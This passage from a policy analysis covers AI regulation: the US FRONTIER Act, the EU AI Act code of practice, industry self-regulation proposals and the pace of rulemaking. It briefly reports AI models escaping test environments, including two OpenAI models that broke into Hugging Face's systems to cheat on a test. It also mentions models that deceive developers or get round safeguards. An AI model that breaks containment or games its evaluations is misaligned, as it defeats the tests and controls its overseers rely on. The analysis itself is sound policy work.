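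Congress could still fund the office through a separate spending bill, as it normally does. The science committee's bill would fund CAISI, but the July text never mentions CAISI, so that money would not necessarily reach the Under Secretary. Congress could easily fix this by restoring what the June draft contained. Otherwise, the office could fall behind, as the FDA did with old medical devices.

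The disagreement over standards is harder to settle. In a September 16 letter, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders for a law under which the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards. They argued that the voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow, and that the summer's escapes from test environments showed that waiting is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act falls short of this request. The Under Secretary would decide what a safety framework must cover, but each company would choose its own risk thresholds, and a private organisation would judge whether its precautions were good enough.

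*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the June draft, explains why Congress might license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests: "Because the tests don't exist yet." It argues that a government standard written now would lock in poor methods, while competing organisations could improve theirs and the Under Secretary could withdraw licences from any whose methods had become obsolete.

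This reply is convincing for only some standards. Nobody can yet write a reliable pass mark for whether a model will deceive its developer. But other rules need no new science. Companies already know how to guard model weights against theft, record what their models do during tests, and cut a test environment off from the internet, and an inspector could check that they do. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, wanted to add language on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. A short list of such rules, in force from the start, would serve the public better than an 18-month wait for complete standards or a law with no standards.

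### Prospects in the next Congress

None of the federal bills is likely to pass in its present form. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would debate and amend the July FRONTIER Act in September, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, with three sponsors from each party. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses and must be reintroduced.

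Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so its likely chair, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The senators will also have an unfinished draft to work from. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to let the government block dangerous models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Like the duty to recall defective cars, a duty of care could apply without waiting for an insight stage. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which the three leading bills now avoid doing.

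## Industry's part in drafting AI rules: the EU code and US standards-body plans

The European Union first wrote general duties for AI developers into law, then settled the details with the industry. The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties take up less than a page. Over the next year, a group of independent experts expanded them into a code of practice after hearing from about 1,000 participants, including the companies. In Musk's April 2023 sequence, the consultation would have come before any rules. In the United States, the head of Google DeepMind and the Treasury Department have proposed giving the industry a larger part, through a body that AI companies would help to run and probably pay for.

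### Drafting the EU code

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and New York's law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties through its AI Office. Legislators told the office to have a code ready by May 2, 2025, three months before the duties took effect. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could write the detailed rules itself, so companies had little to gain by stalling.

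In the summer of 2024 the AI Office asked for written views and received almost 430 responses. It then appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to lead four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The participants first met on September 30, 2024, and included AI developers, smaller firms that build products on other companies' models, researchers, copyright holders and campaign groups.

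The chairs wrote the code, publishing drafts in November, December and March and taking written comments on each. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, two months late but less than ten months after the first meeting. The FAA's drone committee took almost as long to write its recommendations alone.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

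Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework that explains how it will assess its models and how much risk it will accept. Before it releases a model, it must identify the systemic risks, test for them, estimate how likely and how serious they are, and decide whether they are acceptable, leaving a margin for error. It must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. The company then sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning.

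The company must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched and can't find anyone qualified. If something goes wrong later, the company must make a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

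Each company still chooses how much risk to accept, as it would under the FRONTIER Act, but in the EU the AI Office can question that choice and, since August 2026, order changes.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Those that sign can show they comply by following the code. Those that don't must persuade the Commission in some other way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. It can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting fines. The Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, whereas American law set no such deadline for old medical devices.

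### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft of the code listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft narrowed this risk to illegal discrimination. In the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider.

There was a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much weaker models can also reject job applicants unfairly. The Act also has separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. However, its definition of systemic risk expressly mentions effects on fundamental rights. In March 2025, several legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, objecting that a code of practice could not be used to narrow a law they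 had passed.

The final code partly restored the risk. Companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but each company decides whether it has found one. The argument that other rules would deal with discrimination has since weakened, because the EU has postponed many of those rules. One of them, which requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on people's rights, will not apply until December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

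Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the process had favoured the large developers. The chairs held separate workshops with the companies that make general-purpose models. Most other participants joined large online meetings, where they typed questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The Commission replied that the code mainly addressed the developers, and that it would give everyone the minutes of the separate workshops.

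That answer explains why the developers needed workshops, but not why the others couldn't have them too. Developers know best whether a test is practical, but civil rights groups may know more about how discrimination happens. The preference for developers began with the legislators, since the Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and says that civil society and others "may support the process". The drafts don't show whether the workshops or the legal argument moved discrimination off the list. Everyone could see the change and protest before the text was final, whereas smaller American developers could not do so with the White House's secret testing framework.

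### Who signed, and what the AI Office has enforced

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

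For the first year, the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that EU officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, and it can now demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a formal request is itself an offence.

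The European Commission still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and says it may use its formal powers where those are not enough. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close contact with them. Skipping the formal request saves work if those developers' informal answers were good, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

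The summer's escapes from test environments have been a harder case. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies about hacking incidents before its powers began. By October the Commission was investigating them, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November it asked them how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

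It is unclear whether the Act covers these events. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Act's application to the Hugging Face breach was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The code asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's development, but it can only explain how to comply with the Act, not extend the Act to something legislators left out. In 2024 it seemed reasonable to leave researchers alone until they had a product to sell. Writing the duties first gave the EU early protection, but it also fixed the exemptions before anyone had seen a model hack its way out of a test.

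The AI Office is also small. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its compliance team, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power over companies, has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety team. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They also wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary. Using those powers could provoke the US, since President Trump has threatened the EU over a fine it imposed on Google under a different law.

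### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026. The body would operate under federal oversight and get most of its money from the industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever the model's country of origin.

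At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get round safeguards. It would consult the developers on the first tests, then write secret ones of its own so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

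This is the three-stage model with industry deeply involved in every stage. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release. But his company's later draft bill would require a court to agree before the agency could do so.

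Other technology leaders liked Hassabis's plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had helped stop the White House's testing order in May, preferred it to direct government regulation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. It called for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. The plan would give Wall Street and AI companies a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks have an interest because AI models can find weaknesses in their systems. Nobody had settled how to pay for the regulator, which tests it would run or what the SEC would do. The plan may have changed by September,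 since Gadinis describes a body that would report to a Treasury official. The administration's main public step that month was the voluntary accord.

### How FINRA's rules become binding

Both plans are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Firms that want to sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

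FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually with advice from committees of brokers and others, and may ask the public for comments. FINRA's board then votes on the draft and files it with the SEC, explaining its purpose and likely effect on competition. The SEC publishes the proposal, and anyone can comment, usually for 21 days. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws and reject it otherwise. It has 45 days to decide or start a fuller review, and at most 240 days in total. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Fees and minor changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them.

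The industry body writes the first draft, and the supervisor works to a deadline. The public still gets notice and a chance to comment.

The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without waiting for a proposal. That power is partly a constitutional safeguard, because Congress can't let a private body make binding law on its own. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them, and Congress changed the law within weeks. An AI standards body could start as a voluntary effort without a statute, but its tests could not become compulsory until Congress gave a government supervisor similar control.

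### FINRA's record on enforcement and competition

FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted. It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it relied on public records that anyone can check.

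FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had a worse failure. In the early 1990s, share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which the dealers earned at their customers' expense. The association was supposed to police the market, but dealers had too much influence over the association. The SEC censured it in 1996, and it agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement and give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026).

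Christie and Schultz found the pattern in price data that anyone could study. Outsiders would be much less likely to notice that an AI standards body was lenient with its members, unless the body published its test results.

AI companies that met to set standards could also agree on things that had nothing to do with safety. They might set a threshold or a testing fee that burdened a new competitor more than themselves. Even the slowdown Hassabis has in mind would be an agreement among rivals to hold back their products, which would ordinarily raise serious concerns under American antitrust law. Thomas therefore wants Congress to write a narrow exemption for safety coordination that would let companies agree on tests or a pause but not on prices or customers. Thomas also wants the supervisor, rather than the companies, to decide which developers must join, because existing members would benefit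 from setting the criteria in their own favor.

But under Thomas's design, companies that deploy models with downloadable weights would have no part in the organisation and would answer to the government supervisor. These companies compete directly with the organisation's members. Hassabis's plan to put open-source representatives on the board is better on this point.

### How accounting separated its rule-writers from its funders

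For AI, Gadinis wants to copy the way accountants write their standards. In 1973 the profession's own associations set up an international standards committee in London, which operated like a club for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments but no say over the standards. More than 140 countries and territories now require companies to use the standards.

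The US Financial Accounting Standards Board has a similar design, and its members must also cut their ties with former employers. At first the board relied on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, which gave it a reason not to offend them. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed amid false accounts, Congress replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on publicly traded companies, so a company that dislikes a standard can't choose to pay less.

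The change also removed the temptation for donors to seek influence through their gifts. In 2001 the foundation behind the new international board asked Enron for money. An email made public in a Senate investigation shows that an Enron executive asked whether a donation would give the company access to the process.

In an AI version, a full-time board would write requirements for developers, and independent auditors would check whether each developer had met them. Gadinis argues that most of the material already exists, because the leading companies have written safety frameworks, hired outside testers and set up internal reviews. In his view, the EU largely copied these practices into the AI Act. The practices lack a common standard and someone independent to check that each company did what it promised.

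Funders can still influence the board even when it is kept separate from them. In 1993 the American board proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as an expense. Technology companies objected and lobbied Congress. In 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal, and the board settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost. It did not require them to count the options as an expense until 2004, after the Enron scandal had changed the politics.

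Accounting also shows that a good standard needs good auditors. Companies pay their own auditors, and Enron's, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board that inspects auditors and can punish them. Without something similar, AI developers could shop for lenient auditors, which the FRONTIER Act tries to reduce by licensing auditors. Time is another difficulty, as the international accounting standard-setters took 28 years to become independent of their profession, and did so only when the SEC withheld something they wanted.

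### Musk's plan for review by rivals

In July 2026 Musk proposed an arrangement that would need no standards body. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* describes the proposal, which Musk made in an interview with The Economist. Each leading developer would give its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model so they could look for safety and security problems. The companies would also hold a call every few weeks. The government would act only if the developer wasn't dealing with a problem that a reviewer had raised. Musk wanted to start immediately, because he thought even six months was too long to wait.

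He said that an official without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model was fit for release. In 2023 he proposed solving this with a neutral regulator that would learn about the technology. Under the 2026 plan, AI companies would judge each other's models instead.

Rivals have the knowledge to review each other's work and a reason to do it carefully, as Amazon's warning before the June export order suggests. But a company also gains when a competitor's release is delayed, so officials would have to work out whether each complaint was honest. In a group of five or six companies that review each other repeatedly, it is just as likely that each would overlook the others' weaknesses in return for the same treatment. They might also never raise a danger that all of them had accepted, such as training methods that none could fully explain.

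The companies would also have to reveal their best work to the people most able to copy it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not share unreleased models there. xAI is not a member, and joining would be a quick way for Musk to get the regular calls he wants.

### Expertise, speed and a government that can say no

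| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who can reject or change it | Who pays | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Independent chairs, after wide consultation | European Commission | Public funds | AI Office |
| FINRA | Its own staff and board | SEC | Member firms | FINRA, supervised by the SEC |
| US accounting standards | Full-time board without ties to firms | SEC | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Auditors, whom a public board inspects |
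| Hassabis's plan | Standards body, at first with the developers | Federal government, in a way still to be decided | Mostly the industry | Standards body |
| Musk's plan | Nobody | Nobody | Each reviewer | Rival developers |

The strongest reason to let the industry pay is that it can afford the experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that. To stop any one developer from using its funding as leverage, he would collect a levy from the companies that rent out computing power. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are stricter in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would accept only neutral funding for the work of defining what counts as safe. They compare a developer-funded body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial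 crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated.

The proposed division between writing standards and testing models is a good one, because writing the standards costs much less. A board of 15 people could do it for a few million dollars a year, which Congress or a charitable foundation could easily cover. Large-scale tests need costly computing power and many engineers, but who pays for them matters less once someone independent has decided what a model must pass.

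A standards body could also be slow. Hassabis wants it to update its tests perhaps every three months. If each update counted as a rule, and the supervisor took as long to approve it as the SEC is allowed to take, a test could be out of date before it applied. To avoid this, Congress would have to let the body change the tests quickly while requiring approval for the general duties and pass marks. Tests and pass marks are hard to separate, though, because making a test easier weakens the pass mark even if the mark itself stays the same.

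The supervisor also has to understand what it is approving. The SEC has decades of experience with brokers but, as Thomas acknowledges, lacks the technical knowledge to evaluate models for hacking or biological threats. Such an agency could check that the standards body had followed its procedures, yet miss a test that was too easy. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without knowing enough to challenge Boeing's assumptions. The government therefore still has to learn about the technology, even if industry drafts the rules. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, which at least has people who have tested frontier models. He expects the president to control any supervisor after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so he relies on a private board, whose members the president could not dismiss, for independence.

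In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) would accept self-regulatory organisations as one part of AI regulation, but not as a substitute for the rest. Finance also works this way, with FINRA overseeing brokers while the SEC keeps its own power to write rules and punish firms. Hassabis's plan describes the private part of such a system in some detail but covers the public part only briefly.

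Hassabis also does not say who would decide when voluntary review becomes compulsory, or by what measure, only that this could happen quickly once the tests prove "effective and robust". Bengio told Fortune that there must be a precise roadmap for the change. Without one, the companies could keep saying that the tests were not ready. Nguyen and colleagues' account of the science suggests that they would often be right, because benchmarks become less useful over time and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

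To deal with delay, Thomas suggests that the supervisor could ask the organisation for a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the organisation failed to produce a good one. The EU's legislators put similar pressure on the drafters of the code, who finished it within a year of the Act becoming law. An American supervisor would need enough expert staff to make its threat to write the rule itself believable.

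## How long rulemaking takes and whom it hears

Companies will take the threat of rules seriously only if the government can finish a rule in reasonable time. Estimates of how long American agencies take range from about one year to nearly eight, largely because researchers start counting at different points in the process. Other researchers have counted who talks to agencies during rulemaking and found that, on technical rules, it is mostly the companies the rule will bind.

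### Estimates from one year to eight

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) follows 16 rules from the start of work to the final text. They took just over four years on average. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules averaged about a year, the Transportation Department's three, the Environmental Protection Agency's five and a half, and the FDA's seven. Individual rules took from eight months, for one on online shareholder forums, to nearly 14 years, for one on the drug labels that doctors read. The FAA finished its rule on private human spaceflight in just under two years.

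GAO chose the rules at random but from only four agencies, so four years is a rough estimate of how long an AI regulator should expect a rule to take. Some minor rules took as long as major ones, so a rule's importance doesn't fully explain how long it took.

Workplace safety rules take much longer. The 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took seven years and nine months on average, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). A standard for scaffolds on building sites took 19 years. OSHA was slowest in the 1990s and somewhat faster in the 2000s, so it did not slow steadily as procedures were added.

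Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study of rules with large economic effects by Public Citizen, an advocacy group. These rules took about two and a half years on average, counting from their first appearance on the government's agenda of planned rules. Those that began with an advance notice, the step closest to Musk's second stage, took more than four years. Legal Planet points out that the notice may cause delay, or agencies may use it mainly for rules that were going to be difficult anyway.

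*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found that the US Interior Department took longer to finish rules after 1975 but proposed more of them. The paper used the department's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990 to test whether rulemaking has "ossified", as many legal scholars believe, meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies can barely make rules. Until 1975 the department finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. Afterwards it finished only about 40 per cent in that time, but about 65 per cent within a year and 90 per cent within two. Nearly nine in ten proposals became final in both periods.

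The public benefited from the extra months because officials at the National Park Service, part of the department, started to answer the comments people sent them. This was part of the reason the agency's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) had already studied all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also found little sign of paralysis.

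Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Interior study undermines the ossification thesis, and that the people who know particular agencies best consider delay a serious problem. Those people may be remembering the worst cases, which the Yackees think have misled the field. But the Interior Department, which manages parks and protects endangered species, is a poor stand-in for an AI regulator. The study also can't include rules that officials never proposed because they expected too much trouble.

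Much of the disagreement arises because the Yackees start counting at the proposal. GAO's 16 cases averaged about 1.6 years from proposal to final rule. The other 2.6 years, or 62 per cent of the total, came before the proposal. Musk's first two stages fall in that earlier period.

### What takes the time

OSHA spends much of the time before it proposes a rule collecting evidence. Supreme Court rulings require it to show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that employers can feasibly reduce that risk. Lower courts require it to show feasibility industry by industry. Its staff and contractors visit workplaces to find out what employers can do and afford, but generally only where the employer lets them in. It takes at least a year to design a survey and get White House clearance for it. Consulting a panel of small businesses, which the law sometimes requires, adds about eight months.

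The Mine Safety and Health Administration can learn about its industry more easily because the law requires it to inspect every mine at least twice a year. Its officials told GAO that these visits keep their knowledge current. Compulsory access could therefore shorten an AI regulator's insight stage as well as improve it.

Some rules are delayed because officials are busy with other work. OSHA's political heads typically serve about three years and tend to bring new priorities. In 2000 the agency finished an ergonomics rule, on injuries from causes such as lifting and repetitive work, within a year of proposing it. Nearly 50 full-time staff worked on it, compared with the usual five. Work on other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule.

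White House review may delay rules less than its critics think. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an analysis of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. But those rules date from the 1980s, before the present review system.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took about 55 months on average, compared with roughly 100 for the others. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual procedure, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference. Agencies also often miss their deadlines. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the FAA had met Congress's requirements in half or fewer of its rulemakings.

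### Whether negotiating a rule saves time

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the affected groups try to agree on a proposal, expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both expectations on the 35 rules that federal agencies had completed this way by the end of 1996. The rules took a little under two and a half years on average from the announcement of the negotiations. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party left the talks.

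Coglianese found that negotiating rules saved EPA little or no time. The 12 negotiated rules that EPA had finished took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 for its substantial rules generally. When he added EPA's three unfinished negotiated rules as though they had been issued at the end of 1996, the average rose to 3.1 years. Negotiation also took more of officials' time. An earlier study had estimated that negotiation saved EPA 11 months, and the Clinton administration used that finding to promote it, but the study included only four negotiated rules.

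Coglianese found that opponents went to court over six of the 12 negotiated rules. Government Executive's *Study* (1998) put the share for all EPA rules at about a quarter. Twelve rules are too few to prove that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate were a quarter, about one in 18 groups of 12 rules would draw six or more challenges by chance. But the figures don't support the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits either. Philip Harter, who had promoted negotiated rulemaking since 1982, attacked the way Coglianese measured the time rulemaking took. Coglianese replied that Harter was wrong about when the count began.

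Negotiation may be worthwhile for other reasons. In interviews, people who had helped negotiate EPA rules reported learning more than those involved in ordinary rulemaking, and they viewed the results more favorably. Environmental groups, however, were less satisfied than other participants. An AI regulator might reasonably try negotiation on a narrow question, such as what an incident report should contain.

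### An AI rule begun in January 2027

If an AI regulator already had its legal powers and began work on a rule on January 4, 2027, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give it 180 days. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, most measures would begin after 18 months. At GAO's average pace, the rule would take about four years.

Anthropic launched new models on June 9, September 22 and November 9, 2026, about one every 11 weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 puts the record at 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

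| Time allowed | Rule arrives | New models from Anthropic by then, at its 2026 pace | Rise in the best score, on Epoch's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | July 2027 | About 2 | About 7 points |
| 18 months | July 2028 | About 7 | About 21 points |
| Four years | January 2031 | About 19 | About 56 points |

So even in 18 months, AI would improve by slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The four-year figures are much less reliable, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and Fable 5.2 was already ahead of the trend. The index measures general ability, and particular dangers could grow faster or slower.

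If an agency had started a four-year rulemaking in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it would be due to publish the final rule in January 2027. On the usual schedule, it would have published its proposal in mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agency would probably want to add a section on containment, and might have to publish a new proposal to do so.

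The 180-day deadline has the opposite problem. None of the 16 rules GAO reviewed met it. Of the 35 negotiated rules, only the one on Chicago's drawbridges did, by one day.

Some rules would hold up better than others during a long rulemaking. A duty to protect model weights from theft would still make sense for kinds of models that officials hadn't foreseen when they drafted it, while a list of required tests could be useless by the time it took effect. The regulator could put the tests in guidance, which it can usually change without notice and comment, but guidance doesn't bind companies as a rule does.

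### Who talks to an agency before the proposal

A long process also favours people who have the resources to follow it. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, each covering a different industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. They examined contacts with EPA before each proposal, comments on it, and changes after the final rule.

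Before EPA proposed a rule, industry groups had on average 170 times as many informal communications with the agency as public-interest groups did, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the study. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, quotes her figure in *Sen. Warren’s Baseless Criticism of Notice and Comment Rulemaking* but rejects the conclusion she drew from it.

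Early contacts matter because they happen while officials are still deciding what to regulate and which options to study. Once officials have published a proposal, they have a text and an economic analysis to defend. A group that wants a different approach is then asking them to start again, possibly with a second round of comments. Wagner and colleagues suggest that an agency may find it quicker to reject such a comment and risk a lawsuit. A company that already has its main points in the proposal can use the comment period to push for smaller changes.

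Keith Naughton and colleagues reported in 2009 that early comments on Transportation Department rules could also influence what the department later proposed. This is encouraging for smaller groups because anyone can answer an advance notice, while getting a private meeting usually requires knowing whom to call.

Later comments still have some effect. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the Yackees compared almost 1,700 comments on about 30 rules with the changes that agencies then made. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not what others wanted. Most of these rules had attracted little public attention, so a prominent AI rule might turn out differently. Businesses may have more influence partly because they usually know the technical facts best, and an agency has reason to fear losing in court if it ignores a technical mistake they identify.

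Bargaining can continue after the final rule. Wagner and colleagues cite an example from Coglianese in which 267 people and groups commented on an EPA rule about wood preserving, but only three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, which had been very active in the rulemaking, stayed out of the case, and the litigation undercut positions they had won.

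None of this proves that industry captured EPA. The Clean Air Act told the agency to base its limits for existing plants on the results of the best-performing 12 per cent, so its staff had to learn how those plants controlled pollution. A call asking a factory for its measurements counts as a contact, just as a lobbyist's call for a weaker limit does. Wagner and colleagues also consider whether the statute left EPA little room to make concessions, or whether EPA made its early proposals stricter because it expected pressure. To show capture, a researcher would have to compare the final rule with what the evidence supported and find that the contacts explained the difference. Courts seldom made even part of that comparison, because they reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules.

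There is less evidence on AI. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture regulators. The most commonly mentioned method, described by 15 of them, was influencing which issues policymakers pay attention to. That fits the research on early contacts, but it is the opinion of a small group, and the interviews did not measure any change in a rule. The EU code would be a good test because researchers could compare its public drafts with the written comments and the minutes of the developers' workshops.

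### Remedies that agencies have tried

The easiest remedy is to publish a log of contacts. Wagner and colleagues could study EPA's contacts only because the agency had kept records of them. The White House office that reviews rules already has to disclose its communications with outsiders about them. But GAO found in 2009 that the office's reviews had led to changes in 10 of 12 draft rules, and that agencies did not consistently record who had asked for each change. An AI regulator's log would be most useful if it appeared while the rule was still open, so that people who had been left out could ask for a meeting.

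Some groups cannot afford to send anyone to take part in rulemaking. A 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission pay such groups to join its rulemakings. Critics complained that much of the money went to a few groups that already agreed with the commission, and Congress later let the programme lapse. California's utility regulator still pays such groups, but only after it finds that they contributed substantially to its decision. This rewards useful work, but a group must first find the money to do it. There is no firm evidence from either programme of how much the funding changed decisions. In AI, groups would also need access to models and computing power, which a regulator could provide directly.

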